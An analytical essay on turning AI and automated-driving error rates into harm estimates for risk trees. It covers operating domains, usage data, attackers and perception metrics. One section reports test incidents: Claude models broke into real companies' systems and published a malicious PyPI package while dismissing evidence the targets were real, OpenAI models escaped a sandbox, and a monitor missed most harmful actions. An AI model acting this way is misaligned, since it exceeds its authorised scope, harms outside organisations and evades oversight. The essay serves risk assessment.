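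Randomness in a language model's output is a fairly minor problem. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) discusses the pseudo-random number generator, a program whose outputs nobody can practically predict but which always gives the same output for the same starting value. If a language model's software uses such a generator to pick words, an analyst can treat the starting value as part of the input. The model then fails on a fixed set of pairs of prompts and starting values. Ladkin and colleagues note that programs spread over several processors don't always repeat exactly, so hardware may still introduce some variation, but this only adds another random influence on the result.

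It is often simpler to say that each prompt x has its own failure probability, q(x), which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of failure per demand is then the average over all prompts, weighted by how often each occurs in use:

p = sum over prompts of (share of use × q(x))

Running one prompt 1,000 times estimates q for that prompt, while running 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, once each, estimates p. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

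| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts, once each | about 10 failures | about 10 failures |
| One random prompt, 1,000 times | about 10 failures | usually none, but 1,000 if the prompt is a bad one |
| Chance that two attempts at a random prompt both fail | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Both models have a p of 0.01, and an analyst who needs only the failure probability for a single demand can treat them alike. The difference matters when a safeguard relies on repetition. If the software runs each request twice and raises an alarm when the answers disagree, it will catch nearly all of model A's failures, provided two wrong answers rarely match, but it may catch none of model B's. In a fault tree, the two attempts would sit under an AND gate, and multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 would understate model B's risk a hundredfold.

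Repeating prompts can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each. For model A, the tester learns as much about p as from 1,000 different prompts. For model B, the nine extra runs of each prompt add nothing, so the margin of error is about three times as wide as with 1,000 different prompts. Real models presumably fall somewhere between A and B, so a tester needs some repeated runs to find out where, and many different prompts to estimate p.

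The 1,000 prompts also have to come from real use, because an average over prompts a tester made up would be weighted by the tester's choices.

### What an update does to the rate

All of this assumes that the program doesn't change. Daniels and Tudor maintain that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware, and that testing must start again after any change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Littlewood disagrees with them about much else but holds a similar view for safety-critical software. Even a correction can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. The conservative approach is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last change.

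Each new version of the software needs new test results, but BMW gets them without repeating its track experiments. Engineers record the sensor readings and the true positions of the objects on the track, then feed the recordings into each new version and calculate how far away it detects the obstacle. However, recordings from cars with an earlier generation of sensors can't show how well the new sensors perform.

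Developers can do something similar with a language model by storing prompts and rerunning them after each update. How well this works depends on what has changed.

- **The model.** The stored prompts remain usable, but the answers will be different and someone has to judge them again. BMW measures the true distance to an obstacle once and can use it for every later version. A stored reference answer is just as reusable for a sum, but much less so for a summary or a piece of advice.
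- **The instructions.** An application's developer often places standing instructions ahead of every user's request. Changing one sentence of them changes every input the model receives, even if users ask exactly what they asked before. The developer can attach the new instructions to the stored requests and run them all again.
- **The tools.** An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. If the new version runs a different command at the second step, the stored result of the old command is no use, and the developer needs a working copy of the environment in which to run the whole task. A recorded drive has the same weakness once the new software would have steered differently.

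An analyst who needs a figure before the new version has been through these tests could treat the update as an event in the tree. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) judge a development method by its record, using the same formula that BMW applies to its sensor tests. After ten good updates in a row, the formula gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of being bad, assuming the updates are comparable.

Suppose a good version fails on one demand in 10,000 and a bad one on one in 100. The expected failure probability just after the update is then

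11/12 × 0.0001 + 1/12 × 0.01 = 0.0009

This is about nine times the old figure, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the update was bad. The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and ten good updates provide no evidence about how bad the eleventh might be.

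## Bounded operating domains and open-ended inputs

A failure probability holds only for a particular mix of inputs. The makers of an automated car limit that mix by choosing an operational design domain. To be useful in a risk tree, a domain needs a list of the conditions in which the system may run, the frequency of each condition, and a mechanism that keeps the system from running in any others. A product built on a language model may have a clear list but no mechanism to enforce it.

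### A traffic jam as a domain

Werling and colleagues illustrate the list with a simplified traffic-jam system. It follows the car ahead on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day or night and in tunnels, if the doors are closed and everyone is wearing a seat belt. It must not run in rain, in or just before roadworks, just before the car's exit, or once the jam has cleared. Engineers can exclude a condition that the system can't cope with, and Werling and colleagues think this is usually the most powerful way to reduce risk.

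The frequencies come largely from customers' cars. Engineers define each scenario by exact ranges of variables such as speed, and count how often the fleet encounters it. In the blocked-lane example, this gives one encounter every 50 hours.

When it starts to rain, the system asks the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond within a set time, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane. It does the same if it detects a fault that prevents it from continuing safely. The car therefore enforces its own restriction on driving in rain rather than relying on the driver to follow the owner's manual, but this can fail if the car doesn't detect the rain.

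Even for this narrow domain, Werling and colleagues write that "no approach known to us can claim completeness" in finding hazards. They keep the search manageable by first listing only what affects the consequences of a mistake. Rain can make the car more likely to miss an obstacle, but by their reasoning it doesn't change what happens if the car fails to brake, so at this stage one entry for an obstacle covers both wet and dry roads. The engineers consider causes such as rain later, when they estimate how often the mistake happens.

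For a short-lived scenario, engineers can assume that the system fails every time and check whether the resulting risk is tolerable. If it is, the scenario needs no further study. A scenario that occurs once in 10 million hours and severely injures someone one time in ten adds 0.00000001 severe injuries per hour, about 7% of the human rate in the paper's example. This calculation requires a frequency but no knowledge of how the system would behave.

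The same worst-case assumption shows why the mechanism matters. If a share u of the inputs comes from outside the domain, the overall failure probability is

p = (1 − u) × p(inside) + u × p(outside)

Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000 inside its operating domain. Nobody has tested it outside that domain, so the analyst assumes it always fails there. If one input in 100,000 comes from outside, the overall failure probability p is at most 0.00011. If one in 100 does, p could be as high as 0.0101, with nearly all of that coming from untested inputs.

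### What usage data show and miss

The logs of chat assistants are an equivalent of fleet data, and some developers publish summaries of them. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify a representative sample of conversations. Three topics accounted for nearly 80% of use, according to a United Nations University summary. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in a year.

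OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides similar figures up to September 2026. They are useful for broad patterns but much less useful for rare inputs. For the first release, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month, used a language model to sort them by topic, added random noise to protect privacy and rounded the shares to three decimal places. According to UNU, ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. A kind of request that made up 0.04% of them would arrive about a million times a day but appear in the data as a share of 0.000.

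A kind of message that never appears in the sample of 100,000 could still make up about 3 in 100,000 of all messages (at 95% confidence), or 75,000 a day.

The published topics are broad as well. "Practical Guidance" covers tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, and health, fitness and beauty, so it can't show how often people ask about drug doses. OpenAI could find out by searching its own logs, which outside analysts can't access.

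The data exclude business accounts, the coding agent Codex and anyone who gives an age under 18. OpenAI also excluded deleted content and users who had declined to share their messages for training. People may well be more likely to delete conversations about sensitive matters, so these exclusions could bias a safety estimate.

The mix of inputs also changes with the calendar. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use of its Claude models rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

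Suppose a model gets 5% of tax questions wrong and 0.5% of everything else. If tax questions make up 1% of requests in May, a tester who samples then will find an error rate of 0.55%. If they made up 8% on 14 April, the rate that day would have been 0.86%, with no change to the model. Testers can correct for this by estimating a separate rate for each kind of request and reweighting the rates as the mix changes, much as Oboril and colleagues weighted their speed ranges. However, this works only for kinds of request that someone has thought to separate.

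New uses also appear over time. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's website in the three months to February 2026.

These data probably miss most of the input to agents. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article in its chat products takes 13 rounds, while the median session for the same purpose in Claude Code, its coding agent, contains a single human prompt. After that prompt, an agent works from files, web pages and the results of its own commands, none of which a topic label for the prompt describes.

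### Inputs that someone chooses

The inputs considered so far come from people who aren't trying to make the system fail. The detector fails once in 5,000 encounters because one encounter in 5,000 is with someone carrying an umbrella at night. If a person who wanted to cause a crash learned of the flaw, the failure rate would depend on how often that person went out at night with an umbrella.

That attacker would have to stand in the road, whereas someone attacking a language model can send thousands of attempts from a desk and tell other people which one worked. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, independently of the rest, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the successful prompt works reliably, the attacker can reuse it, even if ordinary users would be very unlikely to type it.

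Suppose ordinary users trigger a failure once in a billion requests. If one request in a million comes from an attacker whose method works half the time, the failure becomes about 500 times as common. Testing on a random sample of ordinary requests would not reveal this, however large the sample.

Real traffic to AI systems includes attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including scams, surveillance and hacking. A count of disrupted operations does not measure the rate of attack, because it leaves out operations that nobody noticed.

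Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile people. On this view, an attack can be one kind of hazard in a broader safety assessment, so it has a place in a risk tree. But its probability depends on the attackers, including how many there are and how many attempts they can make before someone stops them. Both can change overnight if someone publishes a method that works.

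### Assessing one application at a time

Khlaaf argues that the sheer number of possible uses makes it intractable to assess a general-purpose model as a whole. The alternative is to assess each application within its own operational design domain. Khlaaf's version describes a domain under five headings:

- the area of application, such as health or law
- the people involved, from users to those who label the training data
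- the part of the system through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics, such as race or age
- the assets at stake

Assessors go through combinations of these and record the hazards they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data don't properly represent some groups of people. The entry combines health, end users, training data and race, and notes that the classifier may miss cancers in patients who aren't white. The assessors then rank each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and repeat the exercise until the remaining risk is acceptable.

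The best argument for assessing one application at a time comes from aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, without first needing a method that covers every kind of vehicle. A narrow application also makes the numbers in a risk tree easier to get. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters can sample its own letters and ask its own doctors which errors matter. A single error rate for the model would be of little use to the hospital, because an invented drug dose could be fatal in a discharge summary but harmless in a short story.

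Khlaaf treats estimating likelihoods as out of scope, so the proposed list has no frequencies. Its headings, such as "health" and "race", help people think of hazards, but software can't easily use them to decide which inputs to refuse. By contrast, a car can check for a condition on BMW's list, such as rain, before the system starts.

A more serious objection is that a narrow product often consists of a broad model behind a text box. A car in a motorway jam will not be in a shopping street a second later, but the hospital's tool could receive a legal complaint straight after a discharge letter, or a letter containing hidden instructions to the model. The model will probably answer fluently in either case, and the hospital's tests on ordinary letters do not measure its error rate on these inputs.

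Companies often set the boundary by telling the model in words which requests to accept. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests how well this works. It uses written policies to turn each language model into 21 special-purpose agents, then sends every agent requests both inside and outside its job, including off-topic ones reworded to get past the policy. To do well, an agent has to refuse the off-topic requests and still accept the others. The subtitle, "When Large Language Models Enter the Wrong Chat, Almost Always!", indicates that the models did poorly. Newer models may do better, but this kind of boundary still depends on the model it is meant to confine.

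The objection doesn't rule out Khlaaf's proposal, because a company can also enforce the boundary with ordinary software, though how much this helps depends on the product.

### From a claims form to the open internet

| Product | List of conditions | Frequencies | What keeps it inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for insurance claim forms | Fixed fields and ten permitted labels | Past forms | Code that rejects incomplete forms and any other output |
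| Customer-service bot | Topics the company has chosen | The company's own logs, after launch | Written instructions, filters, limits on what the bot can do |
| Open chat assistant | Mainly a list of banned uses | Broad topics, which shift over time | Training to refuse, filters, account bans |
| Agent with internet access | A task and, ideally, a list of permitted systems | Little public data on what it reads | Network restrictions and permissions |

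The claims classifier comes closest to a traffic-jam system. Most claim forms have a box for describing what happened, so someone could still write almost anything, including instructions to the model. But at worst, the classifier chooses the wrong one of ten labels. The insurer can work out what each wrong label would cost and, if necessary, assume that the classifier always fails on strange input. The cap on a lane-keeping aid's steering force limits the effect of errors in much the same way.

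A customer-service bot takes in and produces free text, so this kind of limit covers only part of what it does. If the bot can issue refunds, the company can write code that blocks any refund over €50, but it can't write a simple rule that blocks all bad advice. It can use logs to estimate how often customers go off topic, although people trying to get refunds they aren't owed will do so deliberately rather than at random.

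The developer of an open chat assistant wants people to bring new kinds of request, so most unfamiliar inputs are inside the operating domain. The developer lists what is forbidden and leaves everything else open. An analyst can still estimate an error rate for common requests, such as translating an email, but can't exclude difficult requests with a condition like "no rain" for a driving system.

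An agent with internet access can reach new inputs by its own actions. If it follows a link, its next input is whatever someone has put on that page. But an agent's boundary can be physical, because an agent on a machine with no network connection can't reach an outside system. For this boundary to hold, someone has to make sure the connection is off.

### A boundary that nobody enforced

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026, four Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during such exercises. Anthropic analyses the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

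An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The instructions described a boundary but didn't specify which systems the models could attack, and nothing prevented a model from crossing that boundary.

Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

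In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told employees of a made-up company to install a software package that didn't exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database.

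Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. In four separate runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model usually did not stop. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

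In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. By September it had changed its assessment. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the PyPI run, each in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly included that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions.

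The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

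The false description may therefore have been worse than none, since it gave the model a reason to dismiss evidence that its targets were real. An accurate description might have helped, but perhaps only briefly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%. These replays began close to a harmful action, so an instruction at the start of the task might have worked better. But the PyPI run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, long enough for the effect of an early instruction to fade.

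Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. That is probably right for these runs, because the models used a connection that was already open. But OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A network barrier therefore needs its own failure probability, which may rise as models get better at hacking. Testers may also want the connection open, as the UK AI Security Institute did in a separate test of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

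The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic found that its filters for hacking requests would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, in which the model claimed that everything was simulated.

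In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a risk tree, these figures would be conditional probabilities, and they are probably high because the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke it, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in ordinary use. The figure for Opus 5 would imply a severely harmful action in about one agent session in 3,200 if those conditions arose in one session in 1,000, or one in 3.2 million if they arose in one in a million.

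## Which perception errors should count

A raw error rate counts every miss equally, whether the missed car is parked behind the vehicle or stopped right in front of it. An analyst who enters that rate in a fault tree will get the wrong collision rate, and may also choose the wrong detector.

Suppose an automated car drives through a city for an hour. It passes 1,000 vehicles that are parked or moving away and comes up behind 20 that have stopped in its lane. Failing to detect a vehicle leads to a collision one time in a million for the first group and one time in two for the second. These figures are invented.

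| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Parked or departing vehicles missed | 1%, or 10 per hour | 3%, or 30 per hour |
| Stopped vehicles ahead missed | 1 in 10,000, or 0.002 per hour | 1 in 50,000, or 0.0004 per hour |
| All misses per hour | 10.002 | 30.0004 |
| Collisions per hour | 0.00101 | 0.00023 |

Detector A misses a third as many vehicles as detector B but has more than four times as many collisions.

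Real errors are also mostly harmless. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake to avoid an object it had missed. If the object keeps a constant speed, the formula is

required braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (gap − closing speed × reaction time))

At a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stopped car 10 metres ahead requires braking at 4.2 metres per second squared, and one 50 metres ahead requires only 0.7. On two public sets of recorded drives, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds chosen for a critical error. *SToRe3D* (2026) similarly reports that a planner given only some of the surrounding road users soon performs about as well as one given all of them.

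The usual scores don't reflect this difference, because they give no extra weight to a car in the vehicle's path. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that match a real object. Average precision combines the two as the area under a curve of precision against recall. The nuScenes Detection Score, named after a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, gives half its weight to average precision and half to how accurately the detector measures the position, size, speed and other properties of the objects it finds.

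### Comparing the planned paths

One alternative is to let a planner determine which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories. Given a map and the objects around a car, it predicts where the car will be over the next four seconds or so, as a probability for each square of a grid. To score a detector, they run the network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the results:

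score = sum over future moments and grid squares of P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of a square given the true objects, and Q is its probability given the detected objects. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse. The derivation assumes that other road users do not react to the car during those few seconds.

The planner-based score got worse when the researchers removed nearer or faster vehicles, although nobody had built that priority into the network. The nuScenes score hardly changed. The researchers also showed people pairs of faulty detections that the two scores ranked differently by danger. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, people's choices matched the planner-based score 79% of the time. However, some comments suggested that respondents had not understood the task, and opinions about which picture looks dangerous are weak evidence about collisions.

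Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that the score depends on one particular neural planner, so a bad result could be the planner's fault. They instead learn from human driving what a good plan costs, in terms such as control effort and closeness to others, and calculate how sensitive that cost is to each road user's position:

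weighted error = average over road users of (weight × error)

The weight rises with the sensitivity. This avoids relying on a single planner, but both methods measure how much an error affects the plan, not how dangerous it is. In Philion and colleagues' data, the worst-scoring error of a leading detector was a phantom object that would have made the car stop, and the danger of such a stop depends largely on the traffic behind.

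### Weighting objects by distance and course

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use geometry instead of a planner. They give each object three values, based on how far away it is, how close it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and how soon it will do so. Each value is

1 − (x ÷ limit)²

and drops to zero beyond the limit, where x is the distance or time in question. The values then combine into a weight:

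weight = 1 − (1 − distance value) × (1 − passing value) × (1 − time value)

Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the real objects detected divided by the total weight of all real objects. The weights in the numerator are based on detected positions and speeds, and those in the denominator on true ones.

One of the authors' settings has limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. With these limits, a car 20 metres away that will pass at a distance of 10 metres in 4 seconds gets a weight of 0.97. This is not the probability of a collision, since none is expected, and the authors write that "we do not propose probabilities". A car 25 metres ahead of the vehicle, moving at exactly the same speed, gets only 0.31, although it could brake at any moment.

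They tested nine detectors with 1,500 combinations of limits, using a combined score built from this recall and a similarly weighted precision. The ranking differed from the standard one in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 metres off. Many of the detectors had nearly equal standard scores. In one example, the top three had standard scores of 0.889, 0.886 and 0.884. Their weighted scores were 0.926, 0.929 and 0.927, so the first fell to third place.

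### Penalising overestimated distances

A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place. Reporting a truck as too far away is usually more dangerous than reporting it as too close. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, build this into a planning-aware average precision. A detection counts as correct only if

- the four corners of the detected box are, on average, close enough to the true corners, and
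- detected distance − true distance ≤ 0.5 metres, measured to the nearest surface.

They also leave out objects hidden from the car. To test the measure, they took the true positions of objects in simulated drives, moved some by 0.6 metres and let a planner drive with the altered positions.

| Objects moved | Standard average precision | Planning-aware average precision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
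| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 m, moved closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Within 20 m, moved farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For nearby objects, the new measure correctly identifies the dangerous direction, which the standard score misses entirely. For distant objects, the new measure falls just as far, although the driving score barely changes. The paper says its measure represents this difference well, but the two figures, 24.7 and 25.0, are almost identical. The errors were also artificial and all the same size, whereas real detectors make a mixture of errors.

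Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a graded version of the same idea. For each detected object, they calculate

object score = coverage × distance ratio

Coverage is the share of the object's true outline, as seen from the car, that the detected box covers. The distance ratio is the average of true distance ÷ detected distance at three points on the side facing the car, with each ratio capped at 1. The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the ratio, which contradicts the paper's description. If a detector covers 90% of a truck and reports it at 22 metres when it is 20 metres away, the object score is 0.9 × 20 ÷ 22 = 0.82.

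Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* that a detector could get full marks on an early version of the measure by placing every box directly in front of the car, which would keep the car from ever moving. The 2026 measure therefore averages the mean object score with the nuScenes score, but it still gives no extra weight to a truck in the car's own lane.

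### Which scores predict collisions

The obvious test of a safety score is whether detectors that do well on it have fewer collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran this test on eight detector designs, using a version of each from halfway through training and another from the end. In a simulator, each of the 16 detectors drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres with the same driving software. Liao and colleagues report a similar test from their own earlier work. The table shows how strongly scores correlated with collisions in each study, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

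| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | 0.955 | not tested |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | not tested |
| Difference between the ends of planned paths | 0.653 | not tested |
| Liao and colleagues' combined score | not tested | 0.925 |

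In Schreier and colleagues' results, the standard scores predicted both collisions and an overall driving score better than the planner-centred ones did. The driving score combines progress along the route with collisions and traffic offences. The nuScenes score reached 0.852 and average precision 0.805 in predicting it, compared with 0.784 for the planner-centred average path difference. Schreier and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on planner-centred measures alone.

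That conclusion is reasonable but not settled. The study used one planner and one simulator. With only 16 detectors, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.770 runs from about 0.44 to 0.92, which overlaps the interval of 0.75 to 0.97 for the nuScenes score. Some of the detectors are versions of the same design and are probably alike, so the true uncertainty is larger. The study also didn't test Philion and colleagues' own measure. It used the distance in metres between the two planned paths, which counts a metre towards the kerb the same as a metre towards oncoming traffic, even though the shift towards the kerb may be harmless.

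There is separate evidence that distance between paths is a poor measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving* (2026) compares eight planning methods on recorded drives and in simulation. The distance between planned and recorded paths had no clear relationship with driving quality (a correlation of −0.36), whereas a score that included safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90. The collision part alone had a correlation of only 0.45, which the paper attributes to ceiling effects.

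Average precision had a correlation of 0.903 in one study and 0.699 in the other. That gap is larger than most of the differences between scores within either study, so we can't conclude from Liao and colleagues' 0.925 that their measure would beat simple distance weighting, which had a correlation of 0.955. All these correlations are also for whole detectors. A detector that is better at finding distant parked cars is usually better at finding near ones too, so the correlations could be this high even if most individual errors were harmless.

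Training for safety can lower a driving system's benchmark score while also reducing its collisions. Liao and colleagues retrained a driving system to give extra weight to the parts of objects nearest the car. Its nuScenes score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, while its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Those collisions are between planned paths and recorded traffic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that recordings can support comparisons of perception systems, but that claims about driving also need evidence of how the car's movements affect what it observes next.

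### A score is not a frequency

Detectors A and B show why none of these scores can go straight into a fault tree. Suppose safety-weighted recall gives each parked or departing vehicle a weight of 0.1 and each stopped vehicle ahead a weight of 1. Detector A then scores 0.992 and detector B 0.975, so the weighted score still ranks A first, even though A is more dangerous. The weights differ by a factor of 10, but the chances that a miss causes a collision differ by a factor of 500,000. If the weights were those collision probabilities, the weighted misses per hour would add up to the collision rate, but the analyst would need to know the probabilities.

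A fault tree needs an estimate of how often a detector will fail dangerously, and a score's high correlation with collisions doesn't provide one. If every detector in a study had a millionth as many collisions, the correlation would be exactly the same. A score that correlates well with collisions can still help an engineer choose between detectors.

Liao and colleagues try to get from one to the other. They estimate how many collisions a junction would have in a year if automated cars could also use roadside sensors. They assume that automated cars alone would reduce collisions from 10.95 a year to 5.48, and then calculate the effect of better detection as

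change in collisions = correlation × (spread of collisions ÷ spread of scores) × change in score

With their inputs, this is −0.8 × (2.34 ÷ 5) × 7.5 = −2.8, which leaves 2.67 collisions a year. They acknowledge that the calculation rests on strong assumptions. One problem is that the correlation describes differences between detectors, whereas 2.34 is the chance variation in collisions from year to year at one junction. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as −0.2 collisions a year for a junction that starts with one.

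### From missed frames to a crash rate

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) starts from the crash and works back to the detector, as a fault tree does. Its basic unit is the hazardous misperception pattern, which consists of a driving scenario where some wrong action would cause a crash and the sequences of perception errors that would cause that action. For example, while the car waits to turn left across traffic, the detector may miss an oncoming car for long enough that the planner starts the turn. Oboril and colleagues test whether an error changes the planner's safety decision, but their test does not account for how long the error lasts.

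Each pattern contributes

crash probability = P(scenario) × P(error sequence, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

and the analyst adds up the patterns, plus an allowance for any that nobody has thought of. The result is a probability per frame, which converts directly into crashes per hour.

Their worked example uses PointPillars, the same lidar detector as in the motorway calculation, in a city with a 40 km/h speed limit. The car approaches a stopped vehicle and brakes gently.

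1. The tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. Simulation shows that the car can then stop braking for just under half a second before a crash becomes unavoidable, which is another five frames at ten frames per second. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.
2. PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for chance, the authors use upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%.
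3. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is at most 0.0000115 in ordinary scenes and 0.00206 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives 0.0001 per approach.
4. The authors assume a stopped vehicle at every junction, 500 metres apart, and that every sequence of 14 misses causes a crash. The result is at most 0.00000022 crashes per frame.

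That is about one crash every 125 hours from this hazard alone. The figure is a deliberately cautious upper limit, and much of its size comes from having only 67 crowded frames. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the total, even though PointPillars missed slightly fewer cars in them. Using the measured miss rates instead of their upper limits would make the chance per approach about 170 times lower.

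Assuming that misses are independent, by contrast, can make the estimate too low. The paper calls this a fair assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an odd-looking vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were so unusual that PointPillars never detected it, the share of missed frames would rise only from 5.2% to 5.3%, but the chance of 14 misses would be at least 0.001 per approach, ten times the supposed upper limit. An analyst would have to enter such vehicles as a separate case, with their own frequency.

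The method's main advantage is that an engineer can check each number separately. A new detector changes only the miss rates, and a new tracker changes how many misses it takes to cause a crash. A detector's error rate alone doesn't measure the danger, because the same 5% of missed frames would be far more dangerous in a car whose software stopped tracking an object after one missed frame.

### What happens after a language model's answer

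To estimate a harm rate for a language model, we need the same three factors: how often situations arise where a wrong answer could hurt someone, how often the model gives such an answer, and how often harm follows. We can get most of the last factor from equations of motion and a simulator for a car, but for a language model it depends on what people do after they get the answer.

In a narrow application, an organisation can sometimes measure that. Suppose a hospital's tool summarises 1,000 discharge letters a week and gets a drug dose wrong in one letter in 500. If the checking doctor overlooks one such error in ten, and one in 20 of the remaining errors seriously harms a patient, the rate is

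1,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 serious injuries per week

or about one every two years. The hospital could estimate the third number by planting errors in test letters, and the fourth from its records of past medication errors.

An open chat assistant may state the same wrong drug dose to a nurse, a student revising for an exam or a novelist. The developer can perhaps estimate how often the dose is wrong, but it rarely learns who believed the answer and acted on it. If the share of wrong answers that people believe and act on could be anything from one in ten to one in 10,000, the harm rate is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, however precisely the developer measures the error rate.

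Salay and colleagues could assume that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash, rather than estimate their last factor, because the sequence was already rare and the scenario specific. That assumption is of little use for the assistant. At 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's traffic, an error rate of one in 10,000 messages would produce 250,000 wrong answers a day. Counting each one as an injury would give a figure far too high to plan with, and justifying a lower one would take data on what users did with the answers.

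## Disagreement over what counts as a harmful output

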